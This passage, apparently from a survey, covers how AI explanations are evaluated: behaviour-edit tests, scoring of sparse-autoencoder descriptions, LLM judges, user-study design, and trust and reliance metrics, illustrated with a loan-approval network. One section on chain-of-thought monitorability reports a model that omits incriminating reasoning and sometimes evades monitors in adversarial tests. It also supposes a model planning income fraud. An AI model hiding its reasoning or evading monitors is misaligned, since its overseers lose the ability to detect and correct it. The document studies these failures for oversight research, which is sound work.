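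Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from odd model behaviour that they did not induce. Their software collects 30 responses to each prompt, has another model pick out something unexpected, and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30. Each edit with a measured effect can serve as a test question about whether that change will alter the behaviour.

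In one experiment, researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models to read. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Averaging the results across readers would have hidden this difference, so evaluators should report results for each reader separately.

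These two studies also bear on whether a language model knows something about itself that outsiders don't. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped readers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models. They infer that the model has some privileged self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The tasks are too different for one result to refute the other. The bank can judge its model's reasons by the predictions they support without settling whether the model has such self-knowledge.

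### Reasons that are useful for monitoring

A chain of thought can leave out much of a model's reasoning and still alert someone to a dangerous plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor, which may be a person or a program, can use the chain of thought to tell that a model is taking dangerous actions. When such an action requires reasoning, the chain of thought must include the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read, but it may omit the rest.

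METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues for this lower standard. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, accepts that not everything in a chain of thought can be taken at face value, but its experiments suggest that there might be enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adds that a chain of thought should not reflect every detail of the computation, and asks only whether a monitor can identify the key factors behind the answer.

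Suppose the bank's model writes out a plan to falsify an applicant's income but omits the branch manager's remark from its reasons. An auditor looking for fraud could still find it in these incomplete reasons, but a refused applicant could not learn from them that the manager's remark decided the case. Whether reasons are good enough to monitor therefore depends on which factors the monitor is looking for, and the purpose statement should name them.

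Monitorability differs between models. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek and Claude models consistently did better than Qwen models. Among models not trained to reason at length, Qwen 3 scored 59.2% and the older Qwen 2.5 scored 42.2%, a difference that gave some hope that newer models would be more transparent. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports failures of monitoring even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, so having to write down what it can't work out silently would help monitoring but not guarantee that it works.

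The trend has since reversed for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and in adversarial tests it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to examine models besides reading their chains of thought. OpenAI ran the tests itself, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how hard its own model is to monitor.

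### Descriptions of components

A language model's internal activity is hard to interpret because each neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity down into many "features", each active on only a few inputs. There are far too many features for people to describe, so language models write the descriptions and other language models score them.

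*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a typical procedure, which follows a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023:

1. Measure the feature's activation on every token (a word or part of a word) in 50,000 short pieces of web text.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 pieces with the highest activations, and ask it when the feature is active.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, along with five other high-activation pieces and five random ones, and have it predict the activation on each token.
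4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is the description's score.

Other procedures require simpler predictions. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives a judge model 14 passages, and the judge must predict which ones activate the feature. Four were chosen because they activate it, and ten were chosen at random. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" will be right about 71% of the passages.

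Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more serious shortcut on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their descriptions. In one of its tests, the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the description. The website had cropped most of the positive examples so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" if the middle token is marked. Over 500 features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing.

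Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the website's code, and part of that reconstruction is uncertain. When he assumed random positions for the marks in negative examples, the rule's score fell to 0.880. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a score that a rule can beat without using the description is poor evidence that the description is right. To address this, Chen cuts the passages at random points and repeats the test with shuffled descriptions. One commercial model's predictions then had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right description, and 0.013 when it used another feature's.

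A description can score well and still be too broad. If a feature responds only to Italian food, the description "food" will still do well on random passages, because most of them aren't about food. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore adds near misses, which are prompts close in meaning to those that activate the feature but that should not activate it. It also separately scores the feature's effect on the model's output, which the usual procedure doesn't measure. A feature that is active on text about Italian food might have no effect on what the model writes about it.

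A high score also doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the model learned. Chen cites work by Heap and colleagues in which automatic scores were high for sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random parameters. A heatmap method with that result would fail the randomisation test.

The descriptions also may not help anyone understand a particular answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Descriptions of the active features did not improve Claude's predictions, and neither did two other tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. The tools' output usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how one led to the other. Similar tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers had trained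 a model to hide something, perhaps because what the model hid stood out, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already visible in the prompt.

### Language models as judges

Nearly all these tests rely on a language model to read text and give a verdict, which makes them automatic and cheap. Young, for example, paid \$48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge 10,276 cases. But the verdicts are only as reliable as the model's judgment, and the usual check on that judgment can be misleading.

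The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. For example, these figures fit a set of 100 chains of thought in which 16 mention the hint, and the judge finds five of them, misses 11, and wrongly reports a mention in nine others. A judge that always answered "no" would agree with the labels on this set 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava's judge reports 14 mentions in total, close to the true 16, so it might be tolerable for estimating an overall rate. But most of the mentions it reports are wrong, and it misses most of the real ones, so an auditor couldn't use it to find the cases with undisclosed reasons. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons using only chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

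Judges can also favour an answer because of its position in a list, and they may be lenient towards text they wrote. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the second risk by having two models from different companies write descriptions and test each other's. This doesn't correct for biases that both models share. The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of judge. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that two automatic measures of fidelity for written explanations could disagree substantially about which were most faithful.

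Sometimes a judge errs because the evaluator gave it only part of the explanation. Young cut each chain of thought to 4,000 characters before sending it to his panel of three judges. The median chain from one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, had 3,818 tokens, or about 15,000 characters at the usual four per token. The panel therefore received about a quarter of a typical chain from that model and would have missed any hint mentioned later.

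A bank that uses a judge should label a sample by hand, with enough positive cases to measure precision and recall separately. It should also include some reasons taken from other applications. If the judge passes those as often as the correct ones, it isn't checking the reasons against the application.

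## Measuring what people understand and how they rate explanations

A language model is a convenient stand-in for a reader, but the bank's officers and applicants are people who have their own ideas about credit and may feel they understand the network when they don't. A study with people should therefore measure understanding with questions that have right answers and collect ratings separately.

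The evaluator should also mark answers against what the AI model does. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates how well a person's mental model matches the explanation from how well it matches the AI model being explained. If the bank's explanations cite income but its network relies on postcode, an officer can pass a quiz on the explanations and still mispredict the network's decisions.

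### Tests with right answers

| Test | Question for the participant | What a right answer shows | Another way to get it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the network approve this new application? | The person can anticipate the output for similar cases | Knowing what banks usually want |
| Changed input | Would it approve if income were 5,000 higher? | The person knows roughly how much one feature matters here | Guessing |
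| Finding a fault | Does this model rely on something it shouldn't? | The person can detect this kind of fault | Suspecting every model |
| Mental model | How does the network decide? | The person can state a relationship the network uses | Repeating the explanation's wording |

In forward simulation, officers first study some applications with the network's decisions and explanations, and then predict its decisions on new ones. The test should contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so that always answering "approve" is no better than guessing. With 20 questions, someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Some questions should be cases the network gets wrong, because an officer with good judgment will often match a good network's decisions without knowing anything about it.

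Even a high score doesn't show that the officer knows how the network works. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) treat understanding as a set of abilities, such as predicting, intervening and explaining. They note that people can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs. To find out what the explanations add, the evaluator needs a second group that studies the same applications and decisions without the explanations.

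The explanation must not reveal the answer. Suppose officers can see the toy bank's attribution, +6 for income and −3 for the missed payment, while they make their predictions. They can add the two numbers, compare the total with the pass mark of five and correctly predict a refusal without learning anything that would help with another applicant. A counterfactual that begins "You would have been approved if" also reveals the refusal. Correct predictions made this way don't show understanding. The simplest remedy is to withhold explanations in the second phase.

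Officers will have the explanations in front of them at work, however, and an evaluator may want to test them under the same conditions. The evaluator can show an officer the application, the refusal and the explanation, then ask what the network would do if one detail were different. The toy bank's applicant has three points. Another 5,000 of income would raise the score to four, which is still a refusal, while another 10,000 would raise it to five, which is an approval. An officer who answers both questions correctly probably knows the size of income's effect as well as its direction. The test needs changes that alter the decision and changes that don't, and it should avoid any change that the explanation already mentions, because that would only test reading.

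The evaluator can also reverse the question and ask which change would get the applicant approved. This task is the closest to what a refused applicant has to do. Speith and colleagues call the ability it tests "intervening", and they describe a study by Piltaver and colleagues in which participants had to identify the values to change in a decision tree to alter its classification.

To test whether explanations help developers find faults, an evaluator plants a fault, such as the debt-collection column, in some models and leaves others sound. Suppose developers without explanations identify six of ten faulty models and wrongly flag two of ten sound ones. With explanations, they identify nine faulty models but also flag six sound ones. The explanations have mainly made them more suspicious. Asking developers to name the fault would help show which correct answers were lucky guesses. According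 to Speith and colleagues, LIME's inventors ran tests of this kind, in which participants chose between equally accurate classifiers that relied on different strategies and looked for the source of a classifier's failures. Developers' success in finding one planted fault is weak evidence that they would find other kinds, and the task is easier when they know they are looking for a fault.

Finding out a person's whole mental model of a system takes longer than asking them to predict what it will do. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) compares eleven methods, including thinking aloud during a task, explaining the system in one's own words, sorting cards by similarity and drawing a diagram of how the parts relate. Thinking aloud provides rich information but requires a lot of transcription and analysis. Diagrams can be thorough but are slow to make. Predictions give only a limited view of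 the mental model, so the article recommends asking participants how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it.

To score free answers, the evaluator could list the network's real dependencies in advance. Two people who don't know which explanation each participant saw would then count the true statements, false statements and omissions. False statements are better evidence than omissions, because people can rarely put into words everything they know. A closed questionnaire takes less work. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants first predicted an AI's decisions, then rated how relevant three features (parchment colour, word count and year of creation) were to those decisions. If the list includes a feature that the model ignores, the questionnaire also tests whether people know what doesn't matter.

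### How rating scales are built

The best-known rating scale for explanations comes from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so the scale measures a feeling by design. They based nine draft statements on key attributes of explanations from the psychological literature, including sufficient detail, completeness and usefulness. Users rate their agreement with each statement, and the evaluator averages or adds up the ratings.

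*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces an eight-item version, which includes the statements that the explanations contain sufficient details and that they show how accurate the model is. A loan refusal notice could score low on the second statement and still do everything the applicant needs, so an evaluator should report the score for each statement as well as the average.

To show that a scale is reliable, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far answers to the different statements go together. For statements with similar spreads of answers it is approximately:

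alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between them. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) used three statements for each quality and reports an alpha of 0.91 for completeness, 0.63 for soundness and 0.49 for compactness. An alpha of 0.49 implies an average correlation of about 0.24. A long scale can look reliable even if its statements have little in common. Eight statements with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.72, which most researchers would accept.

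Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for their scale, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found 0.746 in a new sample. Both figures are respectable. (Hoffman and colleagues also give an average correlation of 0.71 between statements, which would make alpha about 0.95, so one of their two numbers is probably a slip.)

A scale, like an automatic metric, can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so its validity needs separate evidence. To check the content of their statements, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each one was essential, useful or unnecessary. This gives a ratio from −1 to 1, where zero means that half of the raters approved. Although they leniently counted "useful" as approval, the average was 0.43 both among raters with doctorates and among those who called themselves researchers,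 below the 0.50 threshold the paper cites. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the statement about irrelevant details, which many raters found confusing.

They then tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technologies such as cruise control. The good versions averaged 42.75, and the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, averaged 30.00. The difference was large but narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* < 0.08) because there were so few raters. This is some evidence that the scale detects clumsy explanations, but the study didn't include any that were fluent, detailed and false, which evaluators are more likely to worry about.

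Later scales have gone through similar checks. The System Causability Scale, which Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, has ten statements about the quality of explanations. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) reports that researchers preparing an Italian version dropped one statement and reworded three others because of experts' ratings. A translated scale is a new instrument, so its scores may not be comparable with the original's.

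Scales with different names can also overlap. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used six scales, for satisfaction, understandability, trust, persuasiveness, decision support and cognitive load. Their alphas ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, so each scale was fairly consistent internally. But if people who find an explanation satisfying tend to rate it highly on everything, six high averages may amount to one finding. An evaluator can check this by correlating the scales.

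### Low agreement and usable averages

Alpha concerns agreement between statements. Separately, the people giving the ratings often disagree. One officer may give most explanations a 2 while another gives them a 4, and officers also differ in which explanations they prefer. The average of their scores can still be reliable, because individual differences tend to cancel out. The formula for alpha also applies to raters, with *k* as the number of raters and *r* as the average correlation between two raters' scores across a set of explanations. If *r* is 0.2, an average over five officers has a reliability of 0.56, and an average over 30 has a reliability of 0.88.

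Such an average is good enough to rank explanations for officers in general, but not to predict what a particular officer will think. It can also hide disagreement. If half of the officers rate a long explanation 5 and a short one 1, and the other half do the reverse, both explanations average 3, even though every officer has a clear preference. The evaluator should therefore look at the spread of the ratings before reporting the mean. Adding raters won't remove an error that they all share. If everyone finds a false explanation plausible, a larger sample will only make its high score more precise.

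### What studies measure in practice

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviews 73 papers containing 77 user studies. It identifies 30 components of what it calls a meaningful explanation, in three groups. Eleven concern the explanation itself, such as whether it is sufficient, actionable or easy to understand. Seventeen concern the experience of working with the system, such as mental effort and confidence in the decision. Only two, task performance and the discovery of new insights, concern results.

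Trust in the system was the most common component, appearing in 46 of the 77 studies, followed by understanding of the system (31), satisfaction with the explanation (22) and task performance (20). Kim and colleagues searched for papers with words such as "trust" and "understandable" in the abstract, so the counts for trust and understanding are probably too high for the field as a whole. Their review also left out explanations of images and studies that tested only one condition.

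Only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework that appeared in at least one other paper in the sample. Four used the satisfaction scale of Hoffman and colleagues, and according to the review, none used its original form. That judgement seems too harsh, because what Kim and colleagues describe as the original, nine statements with three possible answers, is the form the 35 practitioners used to judge the draft. Two of the four papers used eight statements and five possible answers, which *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* treats as the standard format. The other two are harder to defend, since one used five statements and seven possible answers, and the other gave no details. *Measures for explainable AI* has since cut the scale to seven statements, so evaluators need to report which version they used.

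In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (October 2025), Mangold, Zietz and colleagues reviewed 65 studies published up to 2023 and counted how many of the questionnaires used in them had been validated.

| What the questionnaire measured | Questionnaires | Validated |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability of the system | 18 | 5 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |
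| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |

Only 26 of the 65 papers rated the explanation itself for usefulness or satisfaction. The rest rated the system or studied its users, so a good result could have come from an accurate model or a pleasant interface rather than the explanation. Mangold and colleagues warn that users may be satisfied and do well without knowing how the system works, and nobody would then notice that the explanations were redundant.

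Nobody knows what the scores from an unvalidated questionnaire mean, even if it is a good one. Validation is a matter of degree. Mangold and colleagues recommend the scale of Hoffman and colleagues as the only validated measure of explanation satisfaction they know of, yet its test on good and bad explanations involved eight people. For understandability, they suggest part of an older questionnaire by Madsen, with statements such as "It is easy to follow what the system does". This measures how easy people think the system is to follow, so it can't replace a prediction test.

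### Participants, tasks and control groups

Experts are hard to recruit. Among the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, those with expert users averaged 24 participants, and one had only two. Studies with lay people averaged 141 participants when those people were the system's intended users and 165 when they were not. The last kind was the most common, making up 33 of the 77 studies. Lay people are the right participants for testing refusal notices, but testing them can't show whether loan officers will understand an attribution, because officers have knowledge that may help them or lead them to see what they expect.

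Simple tasks have a similar drawback. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) classes 69% of the studies it reviewed as tests of general concepts and only 7% as tests in a specific field. It describes the first group as often methodologically sound but remote from real use, with fictional, simplified tasks and no real users. The bank could use both kinds of study, first a simple online task for many lay people to eliminate explanations that nobody understands, then a smaller study with officers and real past applications to test the rest.

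The usual control group receives no explanation. A second control group should receive an empty, or "placebic", explanation, which looks like a real one but adds no information, such as "The network weighed all of your details and reached the best decision." The idea comes from a 1978 study in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people would accept small inconveniences when given an uninformative reason. Without the placebic group, the evaluator can't tell whether a benefit came from the explanation's content or from the extra text and apparent effort. The group with no explanation is still necessary, because empty text might distract people and make the real explanation look better than it is.

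The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly 16 / *d*² people in each group, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. A medium effect of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, and a smaller one of 0.3 requires 178. An average expert study, with 24 people in two groups of 12, can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1.15 or more. Showing each expert both kinds of explanation, in varying order, makes better use of a small sample, but what people learn from the first may carry over to the second.

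Ratings from the same person may be correlated, so treating each one as if it came from a different participant can make an average look more precise than it is. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, 166 people each gave six ratings, for a total of 996. Satisfaction averaged 1.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 1.39, which is about the interval one gets by treating all 996 ratings as independent. If each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the 996 ratings would carry only as much information as about 285 independent ones, and the interval would run from 1.21 to 1.45. The average would still be clearly above zero, but a small difference between two explanations might no longer be distinguishable from zero.

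### When satisfaction and understanding diverge

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used both control groups. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best ages for invented individuals and couples to claim Social Security, the public pension. An online calculator supplied the correct answers, so participants were in effect learning to predict its output. During ten practice problems, everyone saw the correct ages after answering. A third of the participants received nothing else, a third also received an empty explanation and a third an informative one. For someone who should wait until 70, the empty text repeated that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits. The informative text explained that a long lifespan made the higher monthly payments worth waiting for. Participants then solved ten more problems without explanations, for a bonus that depended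 on accuracy.

| Explanation in practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The informative group made significantly smaller errors than the empty group (*p* = 0.0025), but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues tested whether satisfaction was equal and concluded that any difference was probably less than half a point on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.048). A satisfaction survey alone would not have distinguished an explanation that taught people something from one that didn't.

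The informative group earned significantly larger bonuses than the group with no explanation (*p* = 0.036), but its errors were not significantly smaller (*p* = 0.073). This only partly supports the abstract's claim that the informative group significantly outperformed both other groups on the objective measures. The difference in errors was 0.35 years, or roughly 0.45 standard deviations judging by the paper's other figures. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 80 people per group, and the study had 63. Comparing the informative group only with the group given empty explanations would have made the benefit look about 50% larger, at 0.53 years.

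The satisfaction measure was also weak. It averaged three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. Three other statements were about whether the explanations had helped or given insight, which is closer to feeling informed. The two groups' ratings on these did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.091), but they were not shown to be equal either. People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors (correlation −0.32), whereas satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with errors (−0.07). The wording of a scale can therefore determine whether its scores are related to understanding at all. Even the −0.32 is hard to interpret, because participants saw their errors and bonuses before they filled in the survey, and those who had done well may have given the explanations some of the credit.

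In an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, the same team also found that people did better in tests after informative explanations than after empty ones. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people, especially those without expertise in the field, overestimated their understanding after seeing explanations of individual outputs. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test of their mental models. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding of it.

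The timing of the questions therefore affects the answers. The bank could ask officers to rate their understanding right after they read the explanations, then have them predict the network's decisions without telling them their scores, and then ask them to rate their understanding again. If the second rating is much lower, the officers had overestimated their understanding, and they learned this in a study instead of while handling a real application.

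## Measuring trust, reliance and decisions

An officer who understands the network can still follow it when it is wrong, perhaps because checking takes time and applications are piling up. Evaluators therefore need to measure trust and reliance separately from understanding. Trust is an attitude, which they usually record with a questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the network's advice. An officer may distrust the network but follow it to save time, or trust it but override it because they have to sign the decision.

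More trust or reliance is not better in itself. If the network is wrong about 20 applications in 100, an officer who always follows it repeats all 20 errors, while one who always ignores it gains nothing from the 80 correct recommendations.

### Trust as an attitude

*Metrics for Explainable AI* includes a trust scale as well as its satisfaction scale, and many other trust scales exist. *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* (2026) summarises recent reviews, which found no agreed definition of trust, many improvised measures and a heavy dependence on rating scales. Most trust scales were designed for automation in general. The one most used with AI, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), covers qualities such as reliability, security, integrity and familiarity.

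A trust scale has to suit the people who fill it in. Cahour and Forzy's scale covers reliability, predictability and efficiency, and assumes considerable experience with the system. It might work for officers who have used the network for a year, but an applicant who has received a single refusal can't judge whether the network is predictable. The study should also give participants something to lose, such as a bonus that depends on their decisions, because trust by definition involves risk.

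Explanations often raise trust ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote texts to accompany visual explanations, and end users reported significantly more understanding and trust with the texts than with the visualisations alone. Each additional point of self-rated understanding was associated with about 0.68 points more trust. But these ratings don't show that the AI deserved the additional trust.

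To find out whether trust is deserved, the bank could also test a second network that it has deliberately made worse. Suppose officers who see no explanations give the good network an average trust rating of 5.0 out of 7 and the bad one 4.0. With explanations, the ratings are 5.8 and 5.6. Trust has risen for both networks, but the gap between them has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2, so the explanations have made the bad network harder to recognise. The bank would have missed this and counted the explanations as a success if it had tested only the good network.

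### Reliance in two stages

If the bank records only final decisions, it can't tell whether an officer followed good advice or would have made the same decision anyway. A two-stage design solves this:

1. The officer reads a past application and decides whether to approve it.
2. The officer sees the network's recommendation. One group also sees an explanation.
3. The officer decides again, and the evaluator compares both answers with what actually happened to the loan.

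Suppose officers do this for 100 decisions in each group. In 30 cases, the officer is wrong at first and the network is right. In 10, the officer is right at first and the network is wrong. In the other 60, they agree and the officer keeps the first answer. Both are right in 50 of these and wrong in 10.

| Officer's first answer | Network's advice | Cases | Right at the end, without explanations | Right at the end, with explanations |
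|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 | 78 |

With explanations, officers make three more right decisions overall. They switch to right advice in 24 of 30 cases instead of 18, but they also give up a right answer for wrong advice in six of ten cases instead of three.

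The first of these shares, which researchers call relative AI reliance, rises from 60% to 80%. Relative self-reliance, the share of right answers that officers keep when the network is wrong, falls from 70% to 40%. An evaluator who counted only how often officers switched would see a rise from 21 to 30 of the 40 disagreements and might report it as increased trust. In *Toward a Human-Centered Metric for Evaluating Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Esposito, Desolda and Lanzilotti propose a more elaborate measure that also starts from how the AI's decisions change people's own. They present it as a measure of trust, using reliance as a proxy.

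The gain of three decisions depends on how often the network is right when it disagrees with an officer. If it were right in only 20 of the 40 disagreements, the same officers would gain four correct decisions from the explanations (20% of 20) and lose six (30% of 20), so the explanations would do harm. Gains and losses are equal when the network is right in 60% of disagreements. A study in which the network errs more or less often than in real use can therefore reach the wrong conclusion, unless it reports the two shares (here 20% and 30%) separately.

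The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. With the explanations, officers gain six right answers and lose three, so the explanations stop being worthwhile if losing a right answer does more than twice as much harm as gaining one prevents. Ten cases are also too few to measure self-reliance. Reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 40% takes roughly 44 such cases in each group, which means about 440 decisions, and more if the same officers make many of them.

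In this design, officers answer before they see the recommendation and may then defend their answer, whereas at work they might see the recommendation first. The order of the cases can also affect the result, because people who start with high trust in an AI system tend to lose it after seeing errors. The evaluator should therefore vary where the network's errors fall in the sequence.

Even a well-measured increase in reliance needs to be broken down as in the table. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) treats reliance as "demonstrated trust" and compares ordinary counterfactuals with interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single one. Only the interval version significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. When the researchers hid key features from participants, the effect disappeared, and every group relied on the AI in most scenarios.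 Whether the increase was an improvement depends on how often the AI was right in the cases where people changed their behaviour.

### Two specialists and a pneumonia detector

*To Trust or Not to Trust* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler measure that doesn't require users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The user sees the AI's output with its explanation and either agrees or disagrees with the combination. The evaluator then counts four kinds of case, based on whether the user trusted the output and whether it was correct. Trusting a wrong output is over-trust, and rejecting a correct one is under-trust.

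Their measure improves on an earlier one by Lai and Tan, which was the share of outputs that people relied on. If half of an AI's outputs are wrong, a user who relies on all the correct ones and none of the wrong ones scores 0.5 on the earlier measure, while someone who accepts everything scores 1.

The team tried it on the pneumonia detector for chest x-rays, with heatmaps from Grad-CAM. Two radiologists from the same hospital took part. These are the counts in the 2024 preprint:

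| | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output right, trusted | 7 | 1 |
| Output right, not trusted | 57 | 63 |
| Output wrong, trusted | 14 | 13 |
| Output wrong, not trusted | 2 | 1 |
| Share of right outputs that the specialist trusted | 7/64 = 0.1094 | 1/64 = 0.0156 |
| Share of trusted outputs that were right | 7/21 = 0.3333 | 1/14 = 0.0714 |

The preprint uses "precision" for the share of correct outputs that a specialist trusted and "recall" for the share of trusted outputs that were correct. This reverses normal usage, and the journal version of April 2026 swaps the names. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues reprint the scores under the preprint's names, so a reader who assumes the usual definitions will misread them.

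A more serious problem is that the preprint and the journal version disagree on the counts for wrong outputs. According to the preprint, specialist 1 trusted 14 of the 16 wrong outputs but only seven of the 64 right ones, which is far worse than accepting outputs at random. The journal version swaps the trusted and rejected counts for wrong outputs, so the specialist trusted only two of the 16. Specialist 1 would then have trusted about one in eight outputs whether they were right or wrong, which would amount to general distrust. The journal version also swaps these counts for specialist 2, giving one wrong output trusted and 15 rejected.

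The journal version doesn't show which is correct. According to its summary, specialist 1 trusted 21 outputs in total, which fits the preprint (7 + 14). But in its comparison of the 40 images that both specialists saw, specialist 1 trusted six, which fits the new matrices (4 + 2). The paper's conclusion that neither radiologist trusted the system is easier to reconcile with the new matrices. In both versions, the specialists trusted 11% and 2% of the correct outputs, so these are the safest figures to quote.

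Low agreement can have several causes. Specialist 1 rejected the AI's correct output for one x-ray, but later agreed in a follow-up question that the x-ray showed disease. The specialist was presumably objecting to the heatmap, and was right to object if it was misleading. The rejection still counts as under-trust on this measure. The study also measured agreement rather than reliance, because the specialists didn't record a diagnosis before and after seeing the output.

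Two raters can show that an interface failed for them and, if asked, explain why, but they can't show how radiologists in general would respond. The study also had no condition without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the heatmaps helped or hurt. The raters' agreement is hard to summarise too. They gave the same response to 34 of the 40 shared images (85%), but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero because specialist 2 rejected all 40. The journal version calls the study a pilot, although Amengual-Alcover and colleagues used the scores to send the system back for improvement.

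The team combines the two shares into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × trusted right / (2 × trusted right + untrusted right + trusted wrong)

The formula omits wrong outputs that the user rejected. In one of the team's examples, a model classifies 757 of 809 blood cells correctly. A user who trusts every output gets an F1 score of 0.97, despite missing all 52 errors. The team acknowledges that the score is not very sensitive to over-trust. The remedy is to report the share of wrong outputs that the user trusted, which is 100% in this example.

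### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint dated 26 October, is the newest synthesis of the evidence. It pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced this gap to 0.20.

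The same three researchers found this pattern in 2024, when most of the systems they studied were not generative. The gain over people alone was 0.64, and the loss against the better of people or AI alone was 0.23. The bank's officers fit the same pattern. Their first answers are right in 60 of the 100 cases and their final answers in 75 or 78, but the network alone would be right in 80.

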